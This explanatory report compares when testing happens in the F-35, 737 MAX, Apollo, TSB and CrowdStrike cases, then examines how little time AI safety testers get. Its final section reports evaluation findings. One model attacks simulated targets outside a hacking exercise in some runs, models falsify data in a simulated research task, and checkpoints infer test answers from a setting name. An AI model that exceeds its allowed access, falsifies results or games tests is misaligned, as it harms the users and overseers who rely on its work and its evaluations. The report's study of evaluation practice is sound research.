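The Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s for a year, then in July 2024 began taking them with what Defense One (2025) calls a "truncated" version of the TR-3 hardware and software package. All 110 aircraft Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. In 2025 programme officials expected the first combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years behind schedule. Lockheed Martin said it had finished all the TR-3 hardware and software its contract required.

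The halt was a real check, because the government declined to take aircraft that didn't meet the contract. But production continued, so the halt determined who held the unfinished aircraft and did little to limit how many there were. The payment terms didn't help either. GAO found that the contractor could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of its bonus for on-time delivery.

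GAO recommends that programs follow leading companies, which design, validate and produce in repeated cycles and test digital models in simulation before they build, rather than return to doing these steps strictly in sequence. This is consistent with its 2009 criticism of the F-35 for relying on simulators, because the F-35 plan used simulation in place of flight tests. A company that tests a digital model early can find faults sooner and still fly the aircraft afterwards.

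### The Boeing 737 MAX: a fix that outdated the safety assessment

Problems found late in the F-35 program mostly led to added expense and delays. A late design change to the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019.

The change was to flight-control software called MCAS, which lowers the aircraft's nose by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It would act only if the wing met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was under a high load from turning or pulling up. It could move the tail by at most about 0.6 degrees at a time.

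Flight tests began in January 2016 and showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Because slow flight doesn't produce high loads, Boeing removed the requirement for a high load before MCAS could activate. It also let the software move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before, because control surfaces have less effect at low speed. Each change was a reasonable fix for the handling problem, but a single faulty sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow was now enough to trigger MCAS repeatedly and with much more force.

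Early testing had worked up to this point, since it found a real fault while engineers could still correct it. But the correction undermined the original safety assessment, which covered software that acted weakly, at high speed, and only when two conditions held together. None of those limits applied to the revised software. Boeing needed to reassess what would happen if the new version acted when it shouldn't.

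The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and foreign regulators, concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments as MCAS changed. The panel also found that the documents sent to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function, and that information about it had reached separate groups in fragments. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about MCAS's greater authority, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

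The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that, in the simulator tests behind the assessment, Boeing had moved the tail as a runaway MCAS would to see whether pilots coped, but had not simulated the failed sensor that would cause this in practice. A failed sensor also sets off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews in the accidents faced a far more confusing emergency than the test pilots had.

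After the first crash, the FAA explained that the change to MCAS had not triggered a new safety assessment because it did not affect high-speed flight, which was considered the most critical phase. Checking whether a change affects anything critical is a reasonable way to decide which old results still hold, provided the list of what is critical is right. In this case, the list ranked flight conditions by danger and left out the new way the software could fail. AI developers have to make the same kind of judgement when they vouch for a model using tests of an earlier checkpoint.

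Boeing had commercial reasons to keep the change small. In its final report of September 2020, a US House committee described pressure to catch up with the rival Airbus A320neo, and a contract under which Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Boeing signed that contract years before the aircraft first flew. A full new assessment might have led to a simulator training requirement, which would have triggered the payments.

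When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, airlines were flying nearly 400 of them. Boeing kept building more until January 2020 and parked them. US regulators did not let the MAX fly again for 20 months. Under the break-even rule, which counts weeks, skipping the 2016 reassessment would have appeared to save time.

### Apollo: testing everything at once

The strongest case for aggressive testing comes from the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Wernher von Braun's engineers, who designed it, had planned to test one stage at a time, first flying a live first stage with dummy stages on top, then adding each live upper stage once the stage below it had worked.

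George Mueller took over NASA's human spaceflight programme in September 1963, and two officials soon told him the chance of reaching the Moon by the end of the decade was about one in ten. That November he ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first Saturn V would fly with all its stages live and a real spacecraft on top. Von Braun later wrote that the idea had sounded reckless to him, but he could not fault Mueller's reasoning.

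Suppose each of the three stages has a one-in-four chance of failing on its first live flight, after which engineers fix it for good. Testing one stage at a time takes three flights plus one for every failure, or 3.75 on average, while all-up testing takes one flight plus one for every failure, or 1.75. The drawback of all-up testing is that a failed first stage destroys the good stages above it. NASA couldn't reuse any part of the rocket, so it would lose little else.

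All-up flights are also more realistic. Hydrogen fuel takes up a lot of room, so a dummy stage filled with water would have been much shorter than a real one, and the rocket would have flown and vibrated differently. As in Thomke and Bell's model, a few realistic tests can be more useful than many crude ones.

Apollo 4, the first flight of the Saturn V, went almost perfectly in November 1967. The third stage restarted in orbit, and the capsule re-entered the atmosphere at nearly the speed of a return from the Moon. But on Apollo 6, in April 1968, the first stage shook lengthwise for about half a minute. Two of the second stage's five engines shut down early, one because a fuel line broke and the other because crossed wires sent it a command meant for another engine. The third stage then failed to restart.

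NASA's engineers found that the line had vibrated until it broke because there was no air around it in space. On the ground, air had condensed on the cold line and damped the vibration. They redesigned the line, altered the first stage to suppress the shaking and tested both changes on the ground. The next Saturn V, in December 1968, carried the three astronauts of Apollo 8 around the Moon.

Mueller's decision to remove steps from the flight programme was defensible largely because the parts had first been tested on the ground. Roger Bilstein's NASA history, *Stages to Saturn* (1980), describes about 2,000 full-scale firings to cure unstable combustion in the first-stage engine. In some of them, engineers set off small bombs inside the engine to see whether the flame would settle. They also fired complete stages on test stands and shook a full-size rocket to learn how it vibrated. The third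 stage had already flown on a smaller rocket, the Saturn IB. A second stage burst on its stand in 1966 and a third stage exploded in 1967, so some of NASA's worst failures happened before any Saturn V flew.

Apollo also flew its first two Saturn Vs without a crew, so these early tests did not put astronauts at risk. NASA did commit to production early, ordering fifteen Saturn Vs before the first one flew, and the rockets that followed Apollo 6 needed changes, much as the early F-35s did. But a handful of rockets controlled by one agency are far easier to correct than hundreds of aircraft spread across several armed services.

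Apollo 8's success doesn't show that the odds were good. The mission put people on a rocket whose previous flight had suffered three serious failures, with no flight in between to prove the repairs. The shaking returned in the second stage on Apollo 13, where it shut down an engine early. In January 1967, before either flight, three astronauts had died in a fire during a ground test of the Apollo spacecraft. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel. The programme was under the same deadline when it tested the rocket and the spacecraft. Testing boldly worked well for the rocket, where engineers had looked hard for trouble beforehand. The same approach failed for the cabin full of pure oxygen, which they had not examined in that way.

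### Does overlap predict trouble across programmes?

There are cases to support almost any view of overlap. Glass mentions the Pershing I missile, which the US government approved for production more than two years before field testing began, and which met its most important goals without significant cost increases or delays. He also mentions the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, of which the Army bought 146 before tests cast doubt on whether they worked. The government cancelled that programme in 1985. Policy has changed along with the examples. The Defense Department encouraged overlap in the 1960s, then switched to "fly before buy" in 1969 after cracks appeared in the wings of the C-5 transport. In 1977 its own advisers recommended a return to overlap.

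GAO and the department disagreed on this point over the F-22, an earlier stealth fighter. In 1995 GAO objected that the Air Force planned to commit to about 80 aircraft before operational testing was complete, and recommended buying only a few a year until then. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, found the risk acceptable. In *Design Build Concurrency*, a study by the research organisation CNA for the US Navy, Birchler, Groo and Christle (2009) found that the F-22 ended up costing well above its first estimate per aircraft. But they thought continuing modernisation explained the increase, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

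Glass examined 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and that the armed services later deployed. He compared his measure of concurrency, the share of testing left until after production approval, with two outcomes. One was the unit cost as a percentage of the first estimate, adjusted for inflation and the number bought. The other was the delay in reaching service as a percentage of the programme's planned length.

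| Testing left after production approval | Programmes | Average unit cost, % of first estimate | Average delay, % of planned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% or more | 4 | 288 | 49 |
| 33% to 66% | 5 | 233 | 71 |
| Less than 33% | 5 | 193 | 59 |

Costs rose with overlap, but not reliably. The correlation was 0.38 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so overlap accounted for about 14% of the variation in cost growth. The averages also depend heavily on one weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost more than five times its first estimate. Without it, the most concurrent group's average falls to 208%, below the middle group's, but the overall correlation falls only to 0.33.

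Glass reports a correlation of 0.12 between overlap and delay, and concludes that overlap explains almost none of the delay. He prints the number without a sign, but recalculating it from his figures gives −0.12, so programmes with more overlap slipped very slightly less. There are too few programmes to distinguish this from no correlation.

Fourteen programmes are too few to draw a firm conclusion from. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 before statisticians would usually rule out chance, and the observed correlation was 0.38. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.2 to nearly 0.8, so the result is compatible both with overlap being harmless and with its being a leading cause of cost growth.

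Birchler and colleagues studied more programmes, drawn from all the services. They started with 43 and kept the 28 for which they could make fair comparisons. They measured concurrency differently, as the share of a programme's development money that fell in the same years as its production money. The officials they interviewed suspected that both too little and too much overlap would raise costs, so the researchers looked for a U-shaped relationship. They also fitted a curve without assuming its shape, and repeated the fit on thousands of reshuffled samples to see whether the shape held.

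The only result that seemed strong linked growth in development costs to unplanned overlap (overlap beyond what the first plan contained). Unplanned overlap explained 59% of the variation in cost growth, but only 13% once the researchers removed a single programme, an artillery munition called SADARM whose development costs had grown by more than 700%.

The researchers found one pattern that runs against the usual advice. Production costs grew by about 110% on average in programmes that had planned for less than 30% overlap, compared with about 50% in the rest. The difference looks statistically significant, but the researchers chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the curve, and they found the pattern only after trying many combinations. Managers may also plan more overlap when a design already looks sound. In that case, the low-overlap group would contain the harder projects and would do worse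 for reasons unrelated to overlap.

Birchler and colleagues conclude that there is no valid reason to avoid paying for development and production in the same year, but this goes further than their evidence. They found no pattern in 28 very different programmes, which is weak grounds for saying that none exists. Their measure is also rough. As they acknowledge, development money spent during production often pays for improvements to later models, which puts nothing already built at risk. The measure therefore barely distinguishes a programme that upgrades a proven ship from one that builds an untested ship.

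### The programmes that are missing

Both studies leave out weapons that the government cancelled before they were ready for use. Glass needed complete records for deployed systems, so his 14 systems don't include DIVAD. Birchler and colleagues chose mature programmes, and warn that if overlap contributes to cancellations, their results will make it look safer than it is.

A made-up example shows how large this *selection effect* can be. Suppose that four of ten overlapped programmes have a late finding that triples their cost, while the other six end at 1.5 times the estimate. Of ten sequential programmes, one triples in cost and nine end at 1.5 times the estimate. The average cost is then 2.1 times the estimate with overlap and 1.65 times without. If the government cancels three of the four overlapped programmes that tripled in cost, the remaining seven average 1.71, and a researcher who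 studies only finished weapons will see hardly any difference from the sequential average of 1.65.

Because both studies measure delay against each programme's own plan, they also cannot show whether overlap saves time, which is the main reason for using it. An overlapped programme planned for four years might take six, while a sequential one planned for eight takes eight. The overlapped programme would have slipped by 50% but still taken two years less. In 1988, Glass suggested that the department also draw up a plan with as little overlap as possible, only for its most important concurrent programmes, and update it as work went on so that analysts could compare the real programme with it. He expected this to take considerable work.

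Even that comparison would cover only cost and time. Neither study counts accidents or the faults that reached the weapons' users. By this literature's measures of cost and time, the 737 MAX would have looked like a success until its first crash in October 2018.

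## What do software projects show about late testing and continuous testing?

A programmer can change a line of code in a minute and send the new version to every customer the same day, without the metalwork that made it expensive to fix problems found late on the F-35. Repeating a test often costs little too. But a fault that the tests miss can reach millions of people within an hour. In 2018, the British bank TSB ran out of time for tests it had planned. In 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike ran its usual checks, but none of them covered the part that failed.

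### TSB: fitting the tests in before the launch

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which bought TSB in 2015, wanted to move TSB's 5.2 million customers to a British version of its own platform, which its subsidiary SABIS would build and run. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, TSB planned backwards from its desired launch date. In March 2016 it adopted a plan to launch on 5 November 2017, before it had finished working out what the new system had to do.

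Under that plan, the tests would run essentially in sequence. SABIS would build the whole bank and check that its parts worked together, and then TSB's staff would carry out user acceptance testing to see whether the system did what the business needed. When the build fell behind, TSB split the system into portions and began acceptance testing on each one as soon as it was ready. It dropped no tests at this stage, but it learned less from them than it had hoped. In March 2017 managers told the board that only 18% of the test failures were genuine user defects. Most of the rest occurred because the functions being tested were incomplete.

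By September 2017, TSB could not meet the November date. Based on the previous five months, consultants projected that the acceptance tests would take another 33 weeks. If TSB cut the tests to 38,848 cases, they would take 23 weeks and finish at the end of February 2018. TSB's new plan kept slightly more cases than that but scheduled nearly all of them to be finished by the end of December. Almost a month before its board approved the plan, the bank had told the public that it would launch in the first quarter of 2018.

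| Stage | 2016 plan | October 2017 plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| User acceptance tests | March 2017 | December 2017 | Ended in April 2018, with some functions postponed |
| Acceptance tests on real customer data | August 2017 | December 2017 | Ended in April 2018 |
| Separate round of regression tests | None | January 2018 | Never held |
| Tests of speed, security and capacity | July 2017 | November 2017, with extra tests by March 2018 | Ended on 17 April 2018 |
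| Launch | 5 November 2017 | 15 March 2018 at the earliest | 20–22 April 2018 |

The new plan included 15 principles meant to keep the move safe, and TSB departed from three of them to meet its April date. Under those three, it had promised to run fewer activities in parallel, to complete a clean trial transfer of data before the dress rehearsals, and to repeat the acceptance tests once the code was stable. TSB did some regression testing within its other tests but had no time to repeat the acceptance tests separately.

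The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that some parallel testing is useful while a system is being built, but warns that a change made during one kind of test may invalidate another. TSB also lost time by starting to test speed and capacity before the system's functions were complete. Some of those tests failed because functions were missing, and the testers had to rerun them in the little time left.

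### The test on one data centre

TSB's most damaging omission was not testing the new platform under heavy use with both of its data centres running. Both were supposed to serve customers at once, with a load balancer directing each customer to one or the other. TSB had planned to test them together, but in the last weeks it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. Cash machines and some other services already ran on the new platform, and the full test would have stopped the cash machines for three or four hours.

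The fault lay in how the two centres worked together. After the launch, the system sometimes logged a customer in at one centre and sent the next request to the other, which had no record of the login. TSB had reasoned that if the platform could handle the load on half its capacity, it would handle it easily on full capacity. That was sensible as far as capacity goes, but it did not account for how the centres worked together. The managers involved saw the change to the test as purely technical, so they did not document it or take it to the committee responsible for testing.

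TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, and it could not go back to the Lloyds system. In its response to an independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May, TSB (2019) says that every account transferred "to the penny". But up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. Slaughter and May concluded that neither the platform nor SABIS was ready. QA Financial reports that the review found more than 2,000 testing defects at launch, and that the board had heard about only some of them, roughly 800.

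TSB did not fully resolve the problems from its IT meltdown until December 2018, according to *TSB hit with £48m fine over historic IT fiasco* (Fitzsimons, 2022). *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) puts the total cost to the bank at £330 million, including compensation and fraud losses. Regulators later fined TSB a further £48.65 million. The Bank of England says the fine would have been £69.5 million without a discount for settling.

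TSB's board disputes parts of Slaughter and May's review. It stresses that the data centres had inconsistent settings, though they were specified to be identical, and that the board had seen nine successful rehearsals and partial launches, plus a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But the full test might have exposed the inconsistent settings, which is a reason to run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find the fault, and nobody can show that the test would have caught it.

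The overlap was one of several causes. TSB had planned to test both centres on a separate copy of the live platform, without touching the cash machines. It didn't get the copy before the launch because the equipment was being used for extra trial data transfers. Launching some services early also made the test harder to run, because TSB then had to protect customers from its effects. Early commitment can therefore make a company reluctant to run a test, as well as making problems found late more expensive to fix.

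### CrowdStrike: four successes and a field nobody had used

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates it. New program code goes first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to other customers, who can choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules, which define the suspicious behaviour the program looks for, skipped those stages so that the company could protect customers against new attacks quickly.

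In February 2024 CrowdStrike released code for a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20 (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024). This caused no problems as long as rules accepted any value for the 21st input, because the program then didn't need to read it.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases during development | Passed | Every test rule accepted any value for input 21 |
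| Stress test, 5 March 2024 | Passed | The test rule again matched any value |
| Four rules released from 5 March to 24 April | Worked normally | None of them used input 21 |
| Automatic validation of the new rules in July | Passed | The validator assumed that the program would supply 21 inputs |

On 19 July CrowdStrike released the first rule that needed a particular value in input 21. The program tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The update brought down more than 8.5 million Windows systems before CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned the hard way*.

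CrowdStrike says it released the rule based on the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the four earlier successful releases. All three were carried-over evidence. Four successes would be weak evidence even from a random sample of the rules CrowdStrike might release. If 53% of such rules caused crashes, four in a row would still work about 5% of the time. These four rules also all avoided the same input, so they weren't a random sample.

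The company has since added tests that use a specific value in every input, and it now tests each new rule instead of relying on a test of the rule's type. It also checks that the number of inputs matches the definition when the code is compiled (turned into a working program). This check would have caught the mismatch in February because it doesn't require anyone to predict which rules will be written later.

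### Testing every change

Most software teams try to test each change soon after making it. In *continuous integration*, programmers merge their work into a shared version of the program at least daily, and a server automatically builds and tests that version. If a test fails, the programmer fixes or removes the change before others build on it.

Development and testing overlap almost completely in this arrangement, which works because the tests are fast and take little effort to run. In Krishnan and colleagues' terms, testing has low sensitivity to changes in the design. The earlier worked example assumed that a change could set the testers back six weeks. If the tests take ten minutes and need nobody's attention, the developers can rerun them after every change. They don't have to judge whether earlier results still hold, at least for the behaviour that the automatic tests cover.

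Under Thomke and Bell's formula, cutting the cost of each test in the earlier example from £100,000 to £1 would raise the best number of tests from three to about 950.

Frequent tests also make faults easier to locate. If a test passed before a single change and fails after it, the programmer knows where to look first. If 64 changes arrived together, the team may have to split the batch in half, test one half, and repeat, which takes six more runs to isolate one bad change. Continuous integration therefore also helps with the rework cycle, because a programmer repairs a mistake while the work is fresh and little else depends on it.

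Continuous testing helps much less with tests that take months or need rare equipment. TSB could not have repeated its acceptance tests every night. Programmers can replace some slow tests with quick approximations, but a quick test of one data centre would not show how two of them share customers.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

Even automated tests require a lot of computing when thousands of programmers make changes. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google ran about 150 million tests on an average day and still could not test every change individually. Large companies therefore use *regression-test selection*, in which a program picks the existing tests most likely to be affected by a change.

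Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues (2019) describe Facebook's method in *Predictive Test Selection*. When a programmer submits a change, the system uses a map of code dependencies to list every test that the change could affect. That list is often too long, because a change to a widely used component can affect a large share of all the tests. A statistical model trained on earlier changes then estimates how likely each test is to fail, using information such as how often the test has failed before and how closely it is connected to the altered files. The system runs only the tests with the highest estimates.

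Running only selected tests on each change halved the computing cost of testing changes at Facebook, while still catching more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often makes several tests fail, and the system needs to run only one of them to detect the fault. If the system had an independent 5% chance of missing each failure, it would miss a change that fails two tests only 0.25% of the time.

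The 99.9% figure compares the selected tests with the full set, because Facebook's engineers counted a change as faulty if one of the existing tests failed on it. It doesn't measure how many faults the full set misses. Any selection from CrowdStrike's 12 test cases would have scored 100% by this measure, because the omitted tests would have caught nothing more.

Some tests also fail at random, perhaps because a server responds slowly. These *flaky* tests can hide real faults because programmers learn to ignore failures. Micco (2016) reports in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Programmers usually rerun a failed test, but if the program has a fault that appears only occasionally, the second run may pass and they may mistake the fault for a flaky test.

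### Releasing to a few people first

*Staged rollout* can catch faults that the tests have missed. The developer sends a new version to a small group, often called the *canary* group. Engineers watch for crashes, errors and complaints, allowing enough time for problems to appear, then either send the version to a larger group or withdraw it. *Rapid release at massive scale* (Rossi, 2017) describes how Facebook released new versions of its website to employees first, then to 2% of the production system, then to all of it.

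If CrowdStrike had sent its July update to a random 2% of the affected machines and waited, about 170,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Releasing it first to its own staff might have confined the damage to the company. CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. This delays protection for some customers, and attackers can use a new technique against them until they receive the rule that detects it.

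The canary group must be large enough to include at least one machine that the fault affects. The CrowdStrike fault was easy to notice because it crashed many machines. If a fault instead affects only one machine in 10,000, a group of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including an affected machine. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 machines. The engineers also have to recognise the failure, which can be hard because a crashed computer may simply stop sending data.

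Some faults appear only when many people use a system. TSB's pilot included about one person for every 3,000 customers, and a system can work well for 1,600 people but fail when millions log in. A developer who waits a day between stages will also miss a fault that takes a month to do damage.

TSB used a single main move partly because a staged one would have cost more, and partly because customers with several accounts might have found them split between two systems. IBM, which TSB called in during the crisis, described a different approach at another financial organisation. According to IBM, quoted in Computer Weekly, that organisation ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed the problems, then opened the new platform to project members, staff and selected customers before the full launch. IBM was describing its own work, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the ability to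 reverse a trial is an important difference. If the developer can't withdraw a version, releasing it to a first group may reveal a fault whose effects no one can undo.

Staged rollout also makes the first users into testers. That may be acceptable for a misplaced button, but much less so for a fault that could injure somebody. Releasing in stages can reduce the number of people at risk, but the first users still face any risk that remains after earlier testing.

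### Do faults really cost 100 times more to fix late?

Many arguments for early testing rest on the claim that a fault costs 100 times as much to fix after release as at the start. The figure comes largely from Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American defence contractor TRW. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), he combined data from TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Safeguard, an American missile-defence project. He found that on large projects, correcting a mistake in the requirements typically cost about 100 times as much once the software was in use as while the requirements were being written.

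Boehm attributed the increase to the way a mistake in the requirements spreads. An engineer who spots it early changes a sentence in a document. After release, the same correction may mean changing the design, code, manuals and training material, then getting formal approval and running a new round of tests. The increase was much smaller on small, informal projects. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, put it nearer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and add that good design can reduce it even in large critical ones.

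People often repeat the number 100 without those limits. They also cite similar multipliers from an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, a programmer who has investigated the origins of such claims, traced these multipliers to notes for a training course and found no published data behind them.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017) tested the general claim that later fixes take more effort, using records from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The teams used the Team Software Process, in which engineers log each fault, the stages at which it arose and was removed, and how long the repair took. The researchers compared repairs made soon after a fault arose with repairs made in later stages and found no consistent or substantial increase in effort. Late fixes took longer in some comparisons, but generally nowhere near 100 times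 longer.

This is strong evidence against a universal multiplier, but it comes from an unusual group. Teams that record their faults so carefully also tend to review their work early, so they may have fewer deep mistakes left to find at the end. Better tools have also made code easier to change since the 1970s, though this doesn't carry over to repairing AI models, which nobody can edit line by line. The researchers suggest that the effect may be left over from an earlier period and still appear in certain kinds of project.

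The two results mostly concern different faults. Boehm's 100 to 1 ratio applies to requirements mistakes that remain in large, formally managed systems until the software is in use. Menzies and colleagues' records mainly cover faults that disciplined teams found and fixed during development, many of them ordinary coding and design errors. A missing check in one function may take 20 minutes to add whenever it is found, but a wrong assumption about how two data centres share customers may affect everything built on it.

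The average cost per fault can also rise when repairs have not become harder. Suppose a round of tests costs £10,000 to run and each repair costs £500. If an early round finds 100 faults, the average cost is £600 per fault, including testing. If a late round finds only five, the average is £2,500, more than four times as much, although each repair still costs £500. A manager who compares these averages will overestimate the saving from finding faults early.

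Neither Boehm nor Menzies and colleagues set out to measure users' losses from software faults. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty rule in 78 minutes and added the missing check to the program within a week. But its customers had to recover their crashed machines, many of them by hand, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

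## How much time do AI safety testers get, and on which version of the model?

AI developers rarely publish how long testers worked on a model. Most of what outsiders know comes from passing remarks in system cards, testers' own reports, and journalists' unnamed sources. The best-known figures come from the unnamed sources and are the hardest to check.

### From six months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

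The new model was o3, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports.

The two periods may not measure the same thing. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said it had spent six months making the model safer, which included fixing problems as well as testing for them. "Less than a week" is how long some individual testers had. A fair comparison would need the same group's testing time on both models, so it is easier to believe that testing time fell than that it fell by this much.

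No group appears to have published how long it had to test both models, but METR has described its time on o3. METR is a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own. It wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps (quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). In its own report, METR gives the time as three weeks. If the unnamed testers are also right, OpenAI gave different groups very different amounts of time with the same model.

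By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond one company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some unnamed testers had only days to test, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on requests stops them from running large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

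According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received one early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. The model came out on 5 February, so Apollo had at most 12 days before the launch. It found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work, and gave no formal assessment. Google has been vaguer. According to its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, outside testers had "a number of weeks" with one checkpoint.

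OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It states how much time only one outside tester had: Apollo, which tested a near-final version for three days. On two of those days, Apollo could also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had "a limited amount of testing time" and did not complete its tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring while working as an agent.

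| Model | Tester | Time | Version | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Not named | Up to six months | Not stated | Unnamed people |
| o3 (2025) | Some testers | Less than a week | Not stated | Unnamed people |
| o3 (2025) | METR | Three weeks | Pre-release | Tester's report |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Apollo | 12 days at most | Two early checkpoints | Company document |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo | Three days | Near-final | Company document |
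| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | "Limited" | Not stated | Company document |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio (biological risks) | Not stated | Pre-release checkpoint, helpful-only checkpoint, two versions with safeguards | Company document |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan (hidden malicious instructions) | Not stated | Checkpoint with safeguards on | Company document |

These few figures come from different testers doing different work, so they can't establish a trend. They do show that a leading developer has launched its most capable model after giving a specialist in AI deception three days for testing, and the evidence for this no longer depends on anonymous sources.

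### What testers cannot do in a few days

A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but if the model fails, the testers know only that it failed with the prompts and tools they used. Drawing out a model's full ability is called *elicitation*, and it takes trial and error. METR expected o3 to score higher with more elicitation. In an earlier evaluation of o1-preview, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

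This matters most when a developer concludes that a model is below a danger threshold, as OpenAI did for o3 in all three categories it tracks. More elicitation could overturn that conclusion, but not a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites an unnamed person who said testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. If that is true, a three-week test of GPT-4 would have missed them.

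A single attempt can now take more than a day. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser without human help. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours, bringing the total to 41 hours, more than half of a three-day testing window. A tester could run several attempts in parallel, but only with enough computing power and a high enough request limit.

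New tests also take time to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, based on serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. In late 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply for early access partly to develop new evaluations, which suggests that the company also thought this work should start well before a launch.

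Testers can prepare some of this before they receive a model. AISI built a new test for Astra from recent cases in which AI agents had attacked real open-source software projects. In the test, Astra was given a hard hacking exercise on a simulated network where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

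A change in the instructions therefore cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%, and a tester with time for only one version of the exercise would have reported just one of these figures. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalise from results to settings other than the ones tested. Astra also often considered that the network might be fake. When OpenAI published the results, AISI was still running experiments to learn how much this had affected Astra's behaviour.

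Someone also has to read what the model did. By reading transcripts, OpenAI's staff found that some interim checkpoints had worked out part of the answer to a protein-design test from the name of a setting in the test software. The scores alone would not have revealed this. AISI was missing up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning in the long hacking exercises. Mistakes in the tests can take even longer to find. On 22 September, 19 days after the launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on its health tests because it had set the tests up wrongly.

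### Rare behaviour needs many runs

Apollo's three days with Astra were short, but it could send a lot of requests. In one exercise, which simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If each run is independent, the chance of seeing no falsification at all is:

**(1 − rate of the behaviour) ^ number of runs**

The less often a model misbehaves, the more runs testers need to catch it. If Astra falsifies data in 0.17% of runs, the chance of seeing no falsification in 100 runs is 0.9983¹⁰⁰, or about 84%. A tester who did only 100 runs would probably have reported that Astra never falsified anything. It takes about 1,760 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to expose it.

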